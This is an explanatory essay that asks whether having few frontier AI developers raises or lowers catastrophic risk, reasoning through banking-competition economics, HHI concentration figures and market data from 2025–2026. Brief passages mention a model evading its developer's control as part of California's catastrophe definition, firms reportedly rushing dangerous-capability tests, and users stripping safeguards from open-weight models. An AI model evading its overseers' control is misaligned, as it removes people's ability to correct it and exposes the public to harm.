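# Does concentration among frontier AI developers raise or lower catastrophic risk?

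## What is the question, and why look to banks for an answer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Few companies do this, because it takes vast numbers of chips and the money to run them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the best known. In September 2026 all five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced their support.

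People who take the danger seriously still disagree about whether the world would be safer with fewer of these companies or with more.

The case for fewer developers starts with racing, in which firms try to stay ahead of rivals by developing faster than they would jointly choose to. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to release early and test less, and that reason weakens as rivals disappear. Officials can also get to know three companies better than thirty. And a thief has fewer places to steal a model's weights from, the weights being the numbers that encode what the model can do.

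On the other side, a company with no serious rival may grow reckless because it expects a government to save it whatever happens, and it may become too powerful for any government to stop. If a whole economy runs on one or two models, a single hidden flaw can cause failures everywhere at once. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors, and that keeping frontier AI inside a handful of private companies shuts most such people out.

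*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It argues that merging projects would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also temper a race among several. The effect on racing with China could go either way. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target. Forethought's best guess was that centralizing is "probably net bad", and the deciding factor was the chance that a small group would use the project to seize power. Someone who worries mainly about accidents could accept the whole analysis and still favor fewer developers.

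### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. California's statute on frontier developers, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

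The two definitions lead to different expectations about what companies will do. A developer can survive an incident that kills sixty people, but it will then face lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, so it has commercial reasons to prevent one. Economists who model AI races usually have in mind an event that the developer does not survive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe that can start at any company and wipes out what every company has at stake.

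California also defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the frontier moves, and the statute requires a yearly review of the definitions from 2027. The legislators also acknowledged that companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which reducing the number of companies at the frontier would not address.

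### Few firms can still compete hard

Concentration is how much of an industry's output or resources a few firms hold. Competition is how much pressure firms put on each other's profits and choices. An industry can easily be both concentrated and competitive, or neither, though people often use the words as opposites.

If a country had fifty towns with one bank each, and nobody could bank outside their own town, no bank would hold more than a small share of the national market, yet every borrower would face a monopolist. If two companies sold nearly identical AI models to the same customers, who could switch in an afternoon, the market would be highly concentrated, but each company would know that a slightly better or cheaper model would take the other's business within weeks. A merger that reduced the number of developers from three to two could therefore leave the race as intense as before.

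The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is close to zero when many small firms share a market, and it reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Four equal firms have 25 percent each, so the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 625 = 3,750. A merger always adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, in this case 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, counts a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this one was highly concentrated before the merger. In such a market, the department presumes that a merger adding more than 100 points will substantially lessen competition, and this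 merger adds 1,250.

Fifty equal banks, one in each of the fifty towns, have a national HHI of 50 × 2² = 200, which suggests a competitive market, but the HHI within each town is 10,000. The result depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn and what the shares measure, and for AI the choice between revenue, users and chips can change it. Real banking partly resembles this example. *Competition and Stability* (Carletti and Hartmann, 2002) described the sector as fragmented in most countries, with high concentration likely only at the local level. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt noted in the World Bank's *Bank Concentration, Competition and Financial Stability* that small banks often operate where competition is weak, while large banks compete with each other nationally.

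*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) used data on banking crises to test whether concentration is the same as weak competition. It found that concentrated banking systems were more stable, and that rules making it easier to compete were also associated with less fragility. If concentration were simply weak competition, these results would conflict, and adding the rules to the analysis should have weakened the link between concentration and stability, but it did not. The paper concluded that concentration must be "a proxy for something else besides the competitive environment", perhaps the presence of larger and better-diversified banks.

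### Why banks

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027 with an office of the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. EconoTimes reported in November that registration had opened (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

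Banks are a useful comparison because in both banking and AI, private firms profit from taking risks while outsiders bear much of the loss. Economists have explained in some detail how this happens in banks, mainly through three ideas.

Limited liability means that a firm's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $8 of it from its owners and $92 from depositors. It can hold something safe that will still be worth $100 next year, or it can take a gamble with equal chances of ending at $115 or $80. The gamble is worth less on average, at $97.50. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $23 after repaying the depositors, and if it fails, the owners lose only their $8 and the depositors are $12 short. On average the gamble leaves the owners with $11.50, compared with $8 if the bank plays safe.

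Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss, and the owners in this example have an incentive to do it. If depositors knew about the bet in advance, they would want $104 back in the good case to make up for the bad one. The owners' average would then drop to $5.50, and they would do better with the safe choice. Vives (2018), in *Competition and Stability in Modern Banking*, argues more generally that investors who can observe a bank's risk demand compensation for it, so the bank gains nothing by taking extra risk.

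Deposit insurance weakens that check. It is a promise, usually from a public fund, to repay depositors if their bank fails. Governments have good reason to offer it, because banks lend for years but take deposits that customers can withdraw today. Even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once, so a rumour can start a run. Insured customers have little reason to run, but they also have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money. If the bank pays the same premium whether it is careful or reckless, neither its depositors nor its insurer charges it more for taking more risk. Vives adds that a general belief that the government will rescue large banks (too big to fail) has the same effect without formal insurance.

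AI developers have no insured depositors. In one respect that makes their position worse than a bank's, because the people a catastrophe would hurt never lent the company money and so cannot charge it more for taking risks. The company may ignore their losses entirely. Gan calls part of this problem the hazard externality. With three similar companies, each counts only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Even if the three coordinate perfectly in Gan's model, they protect only what they themselves stand to lose. Fudenberg and Koh likewise model a disaster as ending both firms' profits, and remark that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the losses to society.

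Bank economists disagree about whether competition makes banks safer. *Bank competition and financial stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2008) describes the two main views. On the competition-fragility view, more competition makes banks take more risk and fail more often, because it erodes charter value, the future profits a bank would lose by failing. On the competition-stability view, more competition makes banks safer, because banks with market power charge higher interest and their borrowers then struggle to repay. Applied to AI, the fragility view would favour having few developers, and the stability view would favour having many.

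### A long record, and an empty one

Banking has many failures to learn from. In 1907 a failed attempt to corner the shares of United Copper set off runs on the banks that had financed it. The panic brought down New York's third-largest trust company and spread across the country. There was no central bank, so J.P. Morgan pledged capital and persuaded other bankers to join in. The panic led to the creation of the Federal Reserve. After the Great Depression the United States insured deposits, restricted what banks could do and limited the interest they could pay. Those limits came under strain in the 1970s, when money-market funds began competing for savings. Liberalization followed, along with the savings-and-loan crisis and banking crises in other countries. In 2007 Northern Rock became the first British bank since 1886 to fail in a run.

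Governments have changed their views on bank competition over time. Carletti and Hartmann write that US antitrust law did not apply to banks until the 1960s, which fit a view in Congress that too much competition caused bank failures. The European Commission did not apply competition rules to banks until the early 1980s. Researchers can therefore compare countries and decades with tight and loose rules, and they have a lot of data. Berger and colleagues, for example, studied 8,235 banks in 23 countries.

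All that counting has not settled the question. Carletti and Hartmann rejected the idea that competition is generally dangerous in banking, but judged its effects on stability "extremely case-dependent". Nine years later Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011), in *Bank competition and stability*, still saw no academic consensus, and asked instead which national rules make competition more or less harmful. The equivalent question is probably the more useful one to ask about AI.

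Some of the evidence from banking will not apply to AI developers. Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause others, whereas AI developers would more likely run into trouble together because they use similar methods or share the same undetected flaw. A bank's failure also harms outsiders in itself, but an AI developer could go bankrupt without harming anyone beyond its investors and staff, or cause a disaster while highly profitable.

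No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence on AI comes from models and indirect signs. Gan's baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the numbers a scenario and also runs the model at 25 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI might end civilization, includes competitive pressure among them but cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that game-theory models apply only as far as their assumptions do.

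Expert opinion is further indirect evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, lists competitive dynamics as a risk. The comments it collected are mixed. One is that market forces will push firms to release models they know to be dangerous. Another is that developers will want to avoid the backlash from an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

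The companies' behaviour is easier to observe but harder to interpret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make firms spend a good deal on preventing many ordinary accidents, because customers notice when a product is unreliable. It argues that this stops working for catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that preventing them gives a company no dependable advantage, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If this is right, a falling rate of everyday AI failures would be poor evidence of whether competition is making a catastrophe more likely.

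## How concentrated is frontier AI development now?

One can count two, five, six or more than a dozen companies at the frontier in late 2026, depending on whether one judges by what their models can do, how much computing power they use or how much money they earn.

### Test scores

One or two developers at a time have usually led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, since late 2022. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50. By mid-July, six developers did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): Anthropic with 60, OpenAI with 59, Moonshot AI with 57, SpaceXAI with 54, and Meta and Z.ai with 51 each. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX has taken over.

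Google was not among the six, although few developers use more chips. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google's best model ranked tenth on the index and that the company had not released a flagship model due in June. Google has since released its Gemini 4 series. Money and chips evidently do not guarantee a place near the top in any given month.

By December, two developers again held the top places. The four highest entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* were all settings of two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI model scored 62 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI*), and Meta's best model scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta*). These scores are not comparable with July's because the index now uses different tests. In the autumn, the ten highest models on the research group Epoch AI's own capability index also came from Anthropic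 and OpenAI (Epoch AI, *Models*).

California's law uses a different test, the amount of computing used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the state's threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, took about a tenth of the threshold, but it scores about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Counting developers by training compute would leave out DeepSeek and require guesswork, because Epoch has no estimate for most of the leading models of 2026.

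### Computing power and revenue

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last two columns below show each developer's share, based on the middle estimates, and the square of that share, which is used to calculate the HHI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of the five | Share squared |
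|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Five firms with equal shares would score 2,000, so nearly all of the result comes from there being only five firms rather than from one being far ahead.

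The estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose their chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the group often works backwards from electricity use and spending. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other estimates were unchanged, the index would be about 2,450. The figures combine research, training and serving customers, and they leave out Chinese developers, which Epoch has not yet estimated. The shares are also only of the computing used by five companies, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other things.

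Revenue is more lopsided. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. If those two companies were the whole market, their shares would be 62 and 38 percent and the HHI would be about 5,300. If the market were everything sold as generative AI, which the same source puts at close to $200 billion a year, their shares would be about 33 and 20 percent. Together they would contribute about 1,460 points to the HHI, and the rest would depend on how the other firms split the remaining revenue.

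The narrow market leaves out Google and Meta, and the wide one includes many companies that only build products on someone else's model. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own share, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. This difference has little effect on the narrow index, which can't fall below 5,000 with only two firms. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* cites a separate count by The Information, in which the two companies had about 89 percent of the revenue of 34 AI startups.

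### What pushes towards fewer firms

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the main theoretical account of where this market is heading. They worried that the market could tip, meaning that having a lead would help firms extend it until one or a few had nearly all the customers.

One argument for expecting concentration starts with fixed costs. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose it costs $5 billion. A company with 100 million paying customers can cover that with $50 from each, while a company with 10 million needs $500 from each. The larger company can charge less or spend more on the next model. The same model can also write code, edit text and answer medical questions, so a company can train it once and sell it in many industries.

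Frontier AI development has become much more expensive. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, put the cost of training a frontier model in 2024 at hundreds of millions of dollars and reported that the computing used for such models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of this spending rises with the number of customers. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its computing to serve customers and half for research and training, a fixed cost that does not depend on how many customers it has.

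Scarce data and talent also concentrate development. Developers are running out of public text to train on, which favours companies with large stores of their users' writing. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and rich companies can outbid poorer ones for them. INET also described three ways a lead could reinforce itself. A better model attracts users, whose data improve the model. Users get used to one system and are reluctant to switch. And a company with the best AI can use it to build the next one faster.

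OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google owned the most. Google rents capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with both, has begun renting chips to Anthropic and Google. Korinek and Vipra worried that a supplier that also competes with its customers could one day deprive a rival of computing power or favour its own models. Because some suppliers are also rivals, the market may be more concentrated than the shares in the table suggest.

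Fierce competition can reduce the number of firms. Korinek and Vipra noted that in late 2024 the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. That price leaves nothing to pay for training. Epoch AI reports that in late 2025 Anthropic's own optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A company can sustain such losses only while investors or a rich parent company cover them, and some of these backers will presumably stop.

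### What keeps the market open

The cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months. Artificial Analysis found that models just behind the leader became two to three times cheaper within eight days in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

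New companies can still enter frontier development if someone is willing to fund them. xAI had a model among the top three 17 months after its founding. In July, Fortune (2026) described a model released by Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, as matching the models OpenAI and Anthropic released in February. Meituan said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

Much of the pressure that lower-ranked developers put on the leaders comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The twelve leading large open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* come from nine developers, all Chinese. The best of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $1.54 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price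 Analysis* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, at $7.70, five times as much.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyberattack skills and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture-assembly photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills.

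Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The difference may arise because developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide. On any of these estimates, capabilities that only the leading companies have today will be available within a year to anyone with enough hardware, and users will be able to strip out the safeguards.

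Customers do switch between AI developers. The share of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. OpenRouter's users have already decided not to tie themselves to one supplier, so the wider market almost certainly moves more slowly.

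Investors seem to expect customers to leave quickly, too. Z.ai's newly listed shares had risen more than 1,100 percent by mid-July. Then Moonshot released a better model, and Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent in two days, Fortune reported.

### Did the market tip?

Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead and OpenAI had most of the customers as a result. By November 2024, sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra compared models using a ranking in which people judge two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The scores work like chess ratings, so the gap between two models' scores gives the probability that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's. OpenAI's leading model was 37 points above Google's, which gave it a 55.3 percent chance of being preferred, only slightly better than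 even. Against Anthropic's, in fourth place, its chance was 57.7 percent. Korinek and Vipra still thought that the forces towards concentration might eventually prevail.

Two years later, the evidence on capability goes against tipping. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Inertia did not keep OpenAI, the first mover, ahead in revenue either. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025, far below OpenAI's, but had passed it by the summer of 2026.

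The evidence on costs and revenue fits their worry better. The cost of staying at the frontier has kept rising, chip ownership has become more concentrated, and two companies have moved well ahead of the rest in sales. You and Bye note that every other company devoted to building models, including the Chinese ones, was earning less than $1 billion a year at last count. The market seems to have tipped towards two firms, though it is still unclear which of them will come first.

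The past few years provide the least evidence about the third of INET's feedback loops, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If these agents help the leaders more than the followers, leads could lengthen again. The short leads of 2024 and 2025 do not rule this out, because such heavy use is so recent.

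### With the Chinese developers counted

Among American companies alone, "few firms competing hard" fairly describes frontier AI development. Two companies lead, three more have the computing power to join them, and an advantage in quality or price lasts weeks or months.

Including Chinese companies changes the measures of concentration little. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even if Chinese developers used a tenth of the enlarged total, split evenly among six of them, the HHI for computing power would fall only from 2,220 to about 1,810, still just over the line for a highly concentrated market. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and adding them to the narrow revenue market would lower its HHI from 5,300 to about 4,400.

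Chinese companies matter much more when measured by use and capability. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, over a thousand times the level at the start of 2024, according to a Chinese official cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. BOFIT adds that the industry's profits are weak because companies give models away and have yet to earn the income this strategy depends on. Some of these companies may not survive, but while they do, a company formed by merging two American leaders would still have about nine competitors, most of them less than a year behind it and charging a fraction of its price.

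## Does market power make a bank more careful or less?

Two American AI leaders that merged might not earn much more than they did apart, because so many rivals are close behind. If they did earn more, would they take more care? Economists have studied the same question about banks for four decades. Market power makes banks more careful in some models and more reckless in others, and in one it can make them more reckless but less likely to fail. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who picks the risks and what a bank loses when it fails.

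### Having something to lose

A bank's charter is the government licence that it loses if it fails. Economists measure charter value, also called franchise value, as the present value of the future profits that go with the licence, so a dollar of later profit counts for less than a dollar today.

In 1984 Alan Marcus noticed that the owners of an insured bank have two opposite motives, a point Arping (2014) summarizes in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* A bank with little money of its own gains by weakening its balance sheet further, since the insurer will bear more of the losses, while a bank with plenty prefers to strengthen its balance sheet because it wants to keep its charter.

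Michael Keeley connected this to competition in 1990, using a simple model and data on American banks. Allen and Gale (2003), in *Competition and Financial Stability*, explain his argument that deregulation let rivals reduce protected banks' profits, so the owners had less to lose and more reason to gamble with insured deposits. They add that deposit insurance increases the temptation to gamble but isn't necessary for it. The same effect could therefore arise in AI companies.

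### The no-gambling condition

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) turned the argument into a condition that can be checked numerically. In its model, banks compete for deposits in each period by offering interest. Each bank then invests the money either in a prudent asset with a known return or in a gamble that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. At the end of the period, a regulator inspects every bank and closes any that cannot repay its depositors, and the deposit insurer covers the shortfall.

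A bank stays prudent if

G ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V

G is the extra profit the bank can expect this period from gambling, and θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today, and V is the charter value of a prudent bank. If that bank earns the same profit π every period, V = π / (1 − δ). The right-hand side is the chance of losing the charter multiplied by what the charter will be worth next period, in today's money.

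Suppose a bank takes $100 of deposits at 3 percent and lends prudently at 4 percent, so it makes $1 a period. If δ is 0.9, its charter is worth $10. It could instead make loans that pay about 4.67 percent nine times out of ten and bankrupt it the tenth time. Its owners would then expect to make $1.50 this period, 50 cents more than from prudent lending. But their expected loss of charter value would be 0.1 × 0.9 × $10, or 90 cents, so they stay prudent.

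Now suppose rivals bid the deposit rate up to 3.6 percent. The prudent profit falls to 40 cents, the charter value to $4 and the expected loss to 36 cents. The owners have less to protect, so even the earlier gain of 50 cents would be enough to make the bank gamble. The gain has also grown to 56 cents, because a gambling bank pays the higher rate only when it wins. With these numbers, the bank switches to gambling at a deposit rate of 3.4 percent, where the gain and the expected loss are both 54 cents.

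The formula also implies that charter value does little to deter gambles that rarely end in ruin. Suppose the first bank, with its $10 charter, considers a gamble that would ruin it once in a hundred periods. The expected loss is 9 cents, so any larger gain makes the gamble worthwhile for the bank. Even a very profitable firm can have a selfish reason to accept a small chance of ruin, however many outsiders the ruin would hurt.

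A bank's caution also depends on how much its managers value future profits. If the people running the first bank value next period's dollar at 80 cents, the charter is worth only $5 to them and the expected loss falls to 40 cents, so they will take the 50-cent gamble even with no new competition. Corbae and Levine (2024), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, model banks run by such managers, with new banks entering whenever they expect to recover the cost of entry. Lowering that cost brings in more banks, which reduces their profits and makes them riskier. Policymakers in the model can offset this by limiting how much banks borrow or by pushing managers to think further ahead, for example by letting banks take back bonuses. Borrowing limits reduce risk more when managers already think further ahead.

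### How much does one more rival matter?

Competition can also increase risk gradually, rather than at a tipping point as in Hellmann and colleagues' model. In Allen and Gale's model, banks choose from a range of investments in which a higher target return always means a lower chance of success. Banks compete for a limited pool of deposits, so each additional bank pushes up the interest that all of them pay and reduces the margin each earns when its investments succeed. With less to gain from a modest return, every bank aims for a higher, less likely one.

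In the simplest version, where the deposit rate and the chance of success both change in a straight line, the chance of success with n banks is 1 / (n + 2). It is 33 percent with one bank, 25 percent with two, 20 percent with three and 8 percent with ten. These odds are far too bad for real banks, and Allen and Gale advise taking such a stylized model "with a grain of salt". But the pattern is still informative, because a merger from three banks to two raises the chance of success much more than a merger from eleven to ten. Even a monopolist takes too much risk, since the investment with the best average return would succeed half the time.

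The result assumes that the bank chooses its own risk and that having many banks makes profits thin. The second assumption does not always hold. Allen and Gale also describe a market in which every town has two bank offices and customers keep moving from town to town. Once customers have entered one office, they must pay something to switch to the other. If every office is a separate bank, each charges the full monopoly price, because it will never see the customer again. If two national banks own all the offices, customers can punish a bank that overcharges by avoiding it in the next town, so prices can fall close to cost and the two banks can earn thinner margins than hundreds of separate ones. A merger that turned local monopolies into national competitors could therefore destroy charter value.

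Charter value also attracts new banks. Hellmann and colleagues point out that banks will keep entering until the cost of entry matches the charter value they expect, so high profits last only where entry is expensive. They suggest that a government could charge a licence fee if entry is too cheap.

Hellmann and colleagues also doubt that limiting the number of banks is the best way to protect charter value. Even with few rivals, a prudent bank has a reason to offer slightly more interest, take deposits from the others and gamble with that money, because gambling earns more in the short run than investing prudently. A ceiling on deposit rates stops banks from attracting deposits this way. Hellmann and colleagues would combine it with a capital requirement, which makes owners put in a minimum of their own money. A capital requirement alone works less well because it gives owners more to lose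 today but reduces the future profits that make the charter worth keeping.

### When the borrowers choose the risk

The older models treat a bank like an investor buying assets, but most banks lend to people who then decide what to do with the money. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that accounting for borrowers' choices can reverse the older result, so that banks become riskier as their markets become more concentrated.

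Suppose a borrower needs $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns $120 for certain. The risky one returns $132 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the bank charges 5 percent, the borrower keeps $15 from the safe project and an average of $13.50 from the risky one, so the safe one is better. If a bank with market power charges 10 percent, the borrower keeps $10 from the safe project and an average of $11 from the risky one. The higher rate alone gives the borrower a reason to choose the risky project, which has a 50 percent chance of leaving the loan unpaid.

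Competition for deposits still reduces banks' profits in this model. Allen and Gale, whose own model Boyd and de Nicoló extended, explain that the effect on borrowers is larger, so more competition makes the system safer. This result assumes that only borrowers choose how much risk to take. Arping notes that Wagner (2010) showed it can reverse again once banks also control how risky their loans are.

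An earlier version of the paper, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), argued that the older theory had made regulators and central bankers suspicious of competition and led them to encourage mergers as a cure for instability.

The older theory fits AI better on this point. A developer decides for itself how fast to train and how long to test, just as the bank in the Hellmann model chooses its own investments. For Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism to apply, an AI company would have to charge so much that its customers turned to dangerous uses of the model to cover the cost. That could happen in some businesses, but it seems an unlikely route to a catastrophe.

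### A U-shape

Boyd and de Nicoló left out a drawback of lower loan rates. Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out in a 2010 paper that a bank uses the interest from its good loans to cover its losses on the bad ones. When competition lowers rates, fewer borrowers default, but the bank earns less interest from those who repay.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A bank has lent $100 in many small loans, pays its depositors $2 in interest and has no money of its own. It recovers half of any loan that defaults. The higher the rate it charges, the more of its borrowers default in a bad year.

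| Loan rate | Loans that default in a bad year | Interest received | Lost on defaults | Left after paying depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | $8.50 | $7.50 | −$1.00 |
| 5% | 4% | $4.80 | $2.00 | +$0.80 |
| 3% | 3% | $2.91 | $1.50 | −$0.59 |

A hypothetical bank fails in a bad year if it charges 10 percent interest on loans, because its borrowers take too many risks. It also fails at 3 percent, because it earns too little to absorb even a few defaults. It survives at 5 percent. Adding banks to a monopoly market lowers loan rates, so the risk of failure falls at first and then rises. Martinez-Miera and Repullo generally found this U-shape.

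Whether a model produces the U-shape or Boyd and de Nicoló's result depends on whether its loans all default together. Corbae and Levine note that in the models of Boyd and de Nicoló and of Allen and Gale, a bank's whole portfolio either succeeds or fails, so in a bad year the bank has no good loans whose interest could offset its losses. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, some borrowers repay while others default.

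The U-shape in banking does not establish that AI is safest with a number of developers somewhere in the middle. On the competitive side of the U, the risk comes from losses that a bank could have absorbed with more income. Higher revenue could help an AI company survive lawsuits over ordinary accidents, but it could not cover the losses from a catastrophe, which resembles a year in which all of a bank's loans fail at once.

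### More careful and still less stable

In Arping's model, banks can respond to competition by becoming more careful but still fail more often. Arping starts from an objection that a practising banker might raise to the charter value theory, which is that shrinking margins should make a sensible banker more cautious.

The Hellmann model excludes this because its prudent banks never fail. In Arping's model, the return on a bank's loans can fall anywhere in a range, and the bank can shift that range upward by monitoring its borrowers more closely. So even a diligent bank may be unable to repay its depositors in a bad year.

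Suppose a bank's loan revenue is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200, and the bank needs $20 to repay its depositors. It fails 10 percent of the time. Competition raises the amount it needs to $24, which would raise its failure rate to 12 percent if nothing else changed. The bank responds by checking its borrowers more carefully, which raises the top of the range to $220. It now fails 10.9 percent of the time (24/220), so it is more likely to fail than before even though it is more careful.

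Competition raises what a bank pays its depositors, which makes it more tempting to leave losses to the insurer. It also lowers the bank's charter value, so the bank has less to lose if it fails. Both effects encourage recklessness. But competition also brings the bank closer to failure, so each hour spent checking a borrower does more to help the bank survive. Arping proves that this last effect outweighs the other two when the bank has little debt relative to its assets. For heavily indebted banks, competition may still encourage recklessness.

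As long as the bank's capital stays the same, the extra care never fully makes up for the thinner margins. If it did, the bank would be safer than before and would have lost its reason for the extra care. Competition also discourages banks from holding spare capital. Banks with valuable charters hold some voluntarily, while banks in highly competitive markets hold only the required minimum. In the 2019 published version, *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, Arping calls competition "unambiguously destabilizing" in the model.

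Arping therefore warns that regulators who see banks starting to make safer loans may wrongly conclude that the banks themselves are safer. Someone who judged AI developers only by how much they test could make the same mistake, since a company might test more because rivals have made its position more dangerous.

### What a rival's failure is worth

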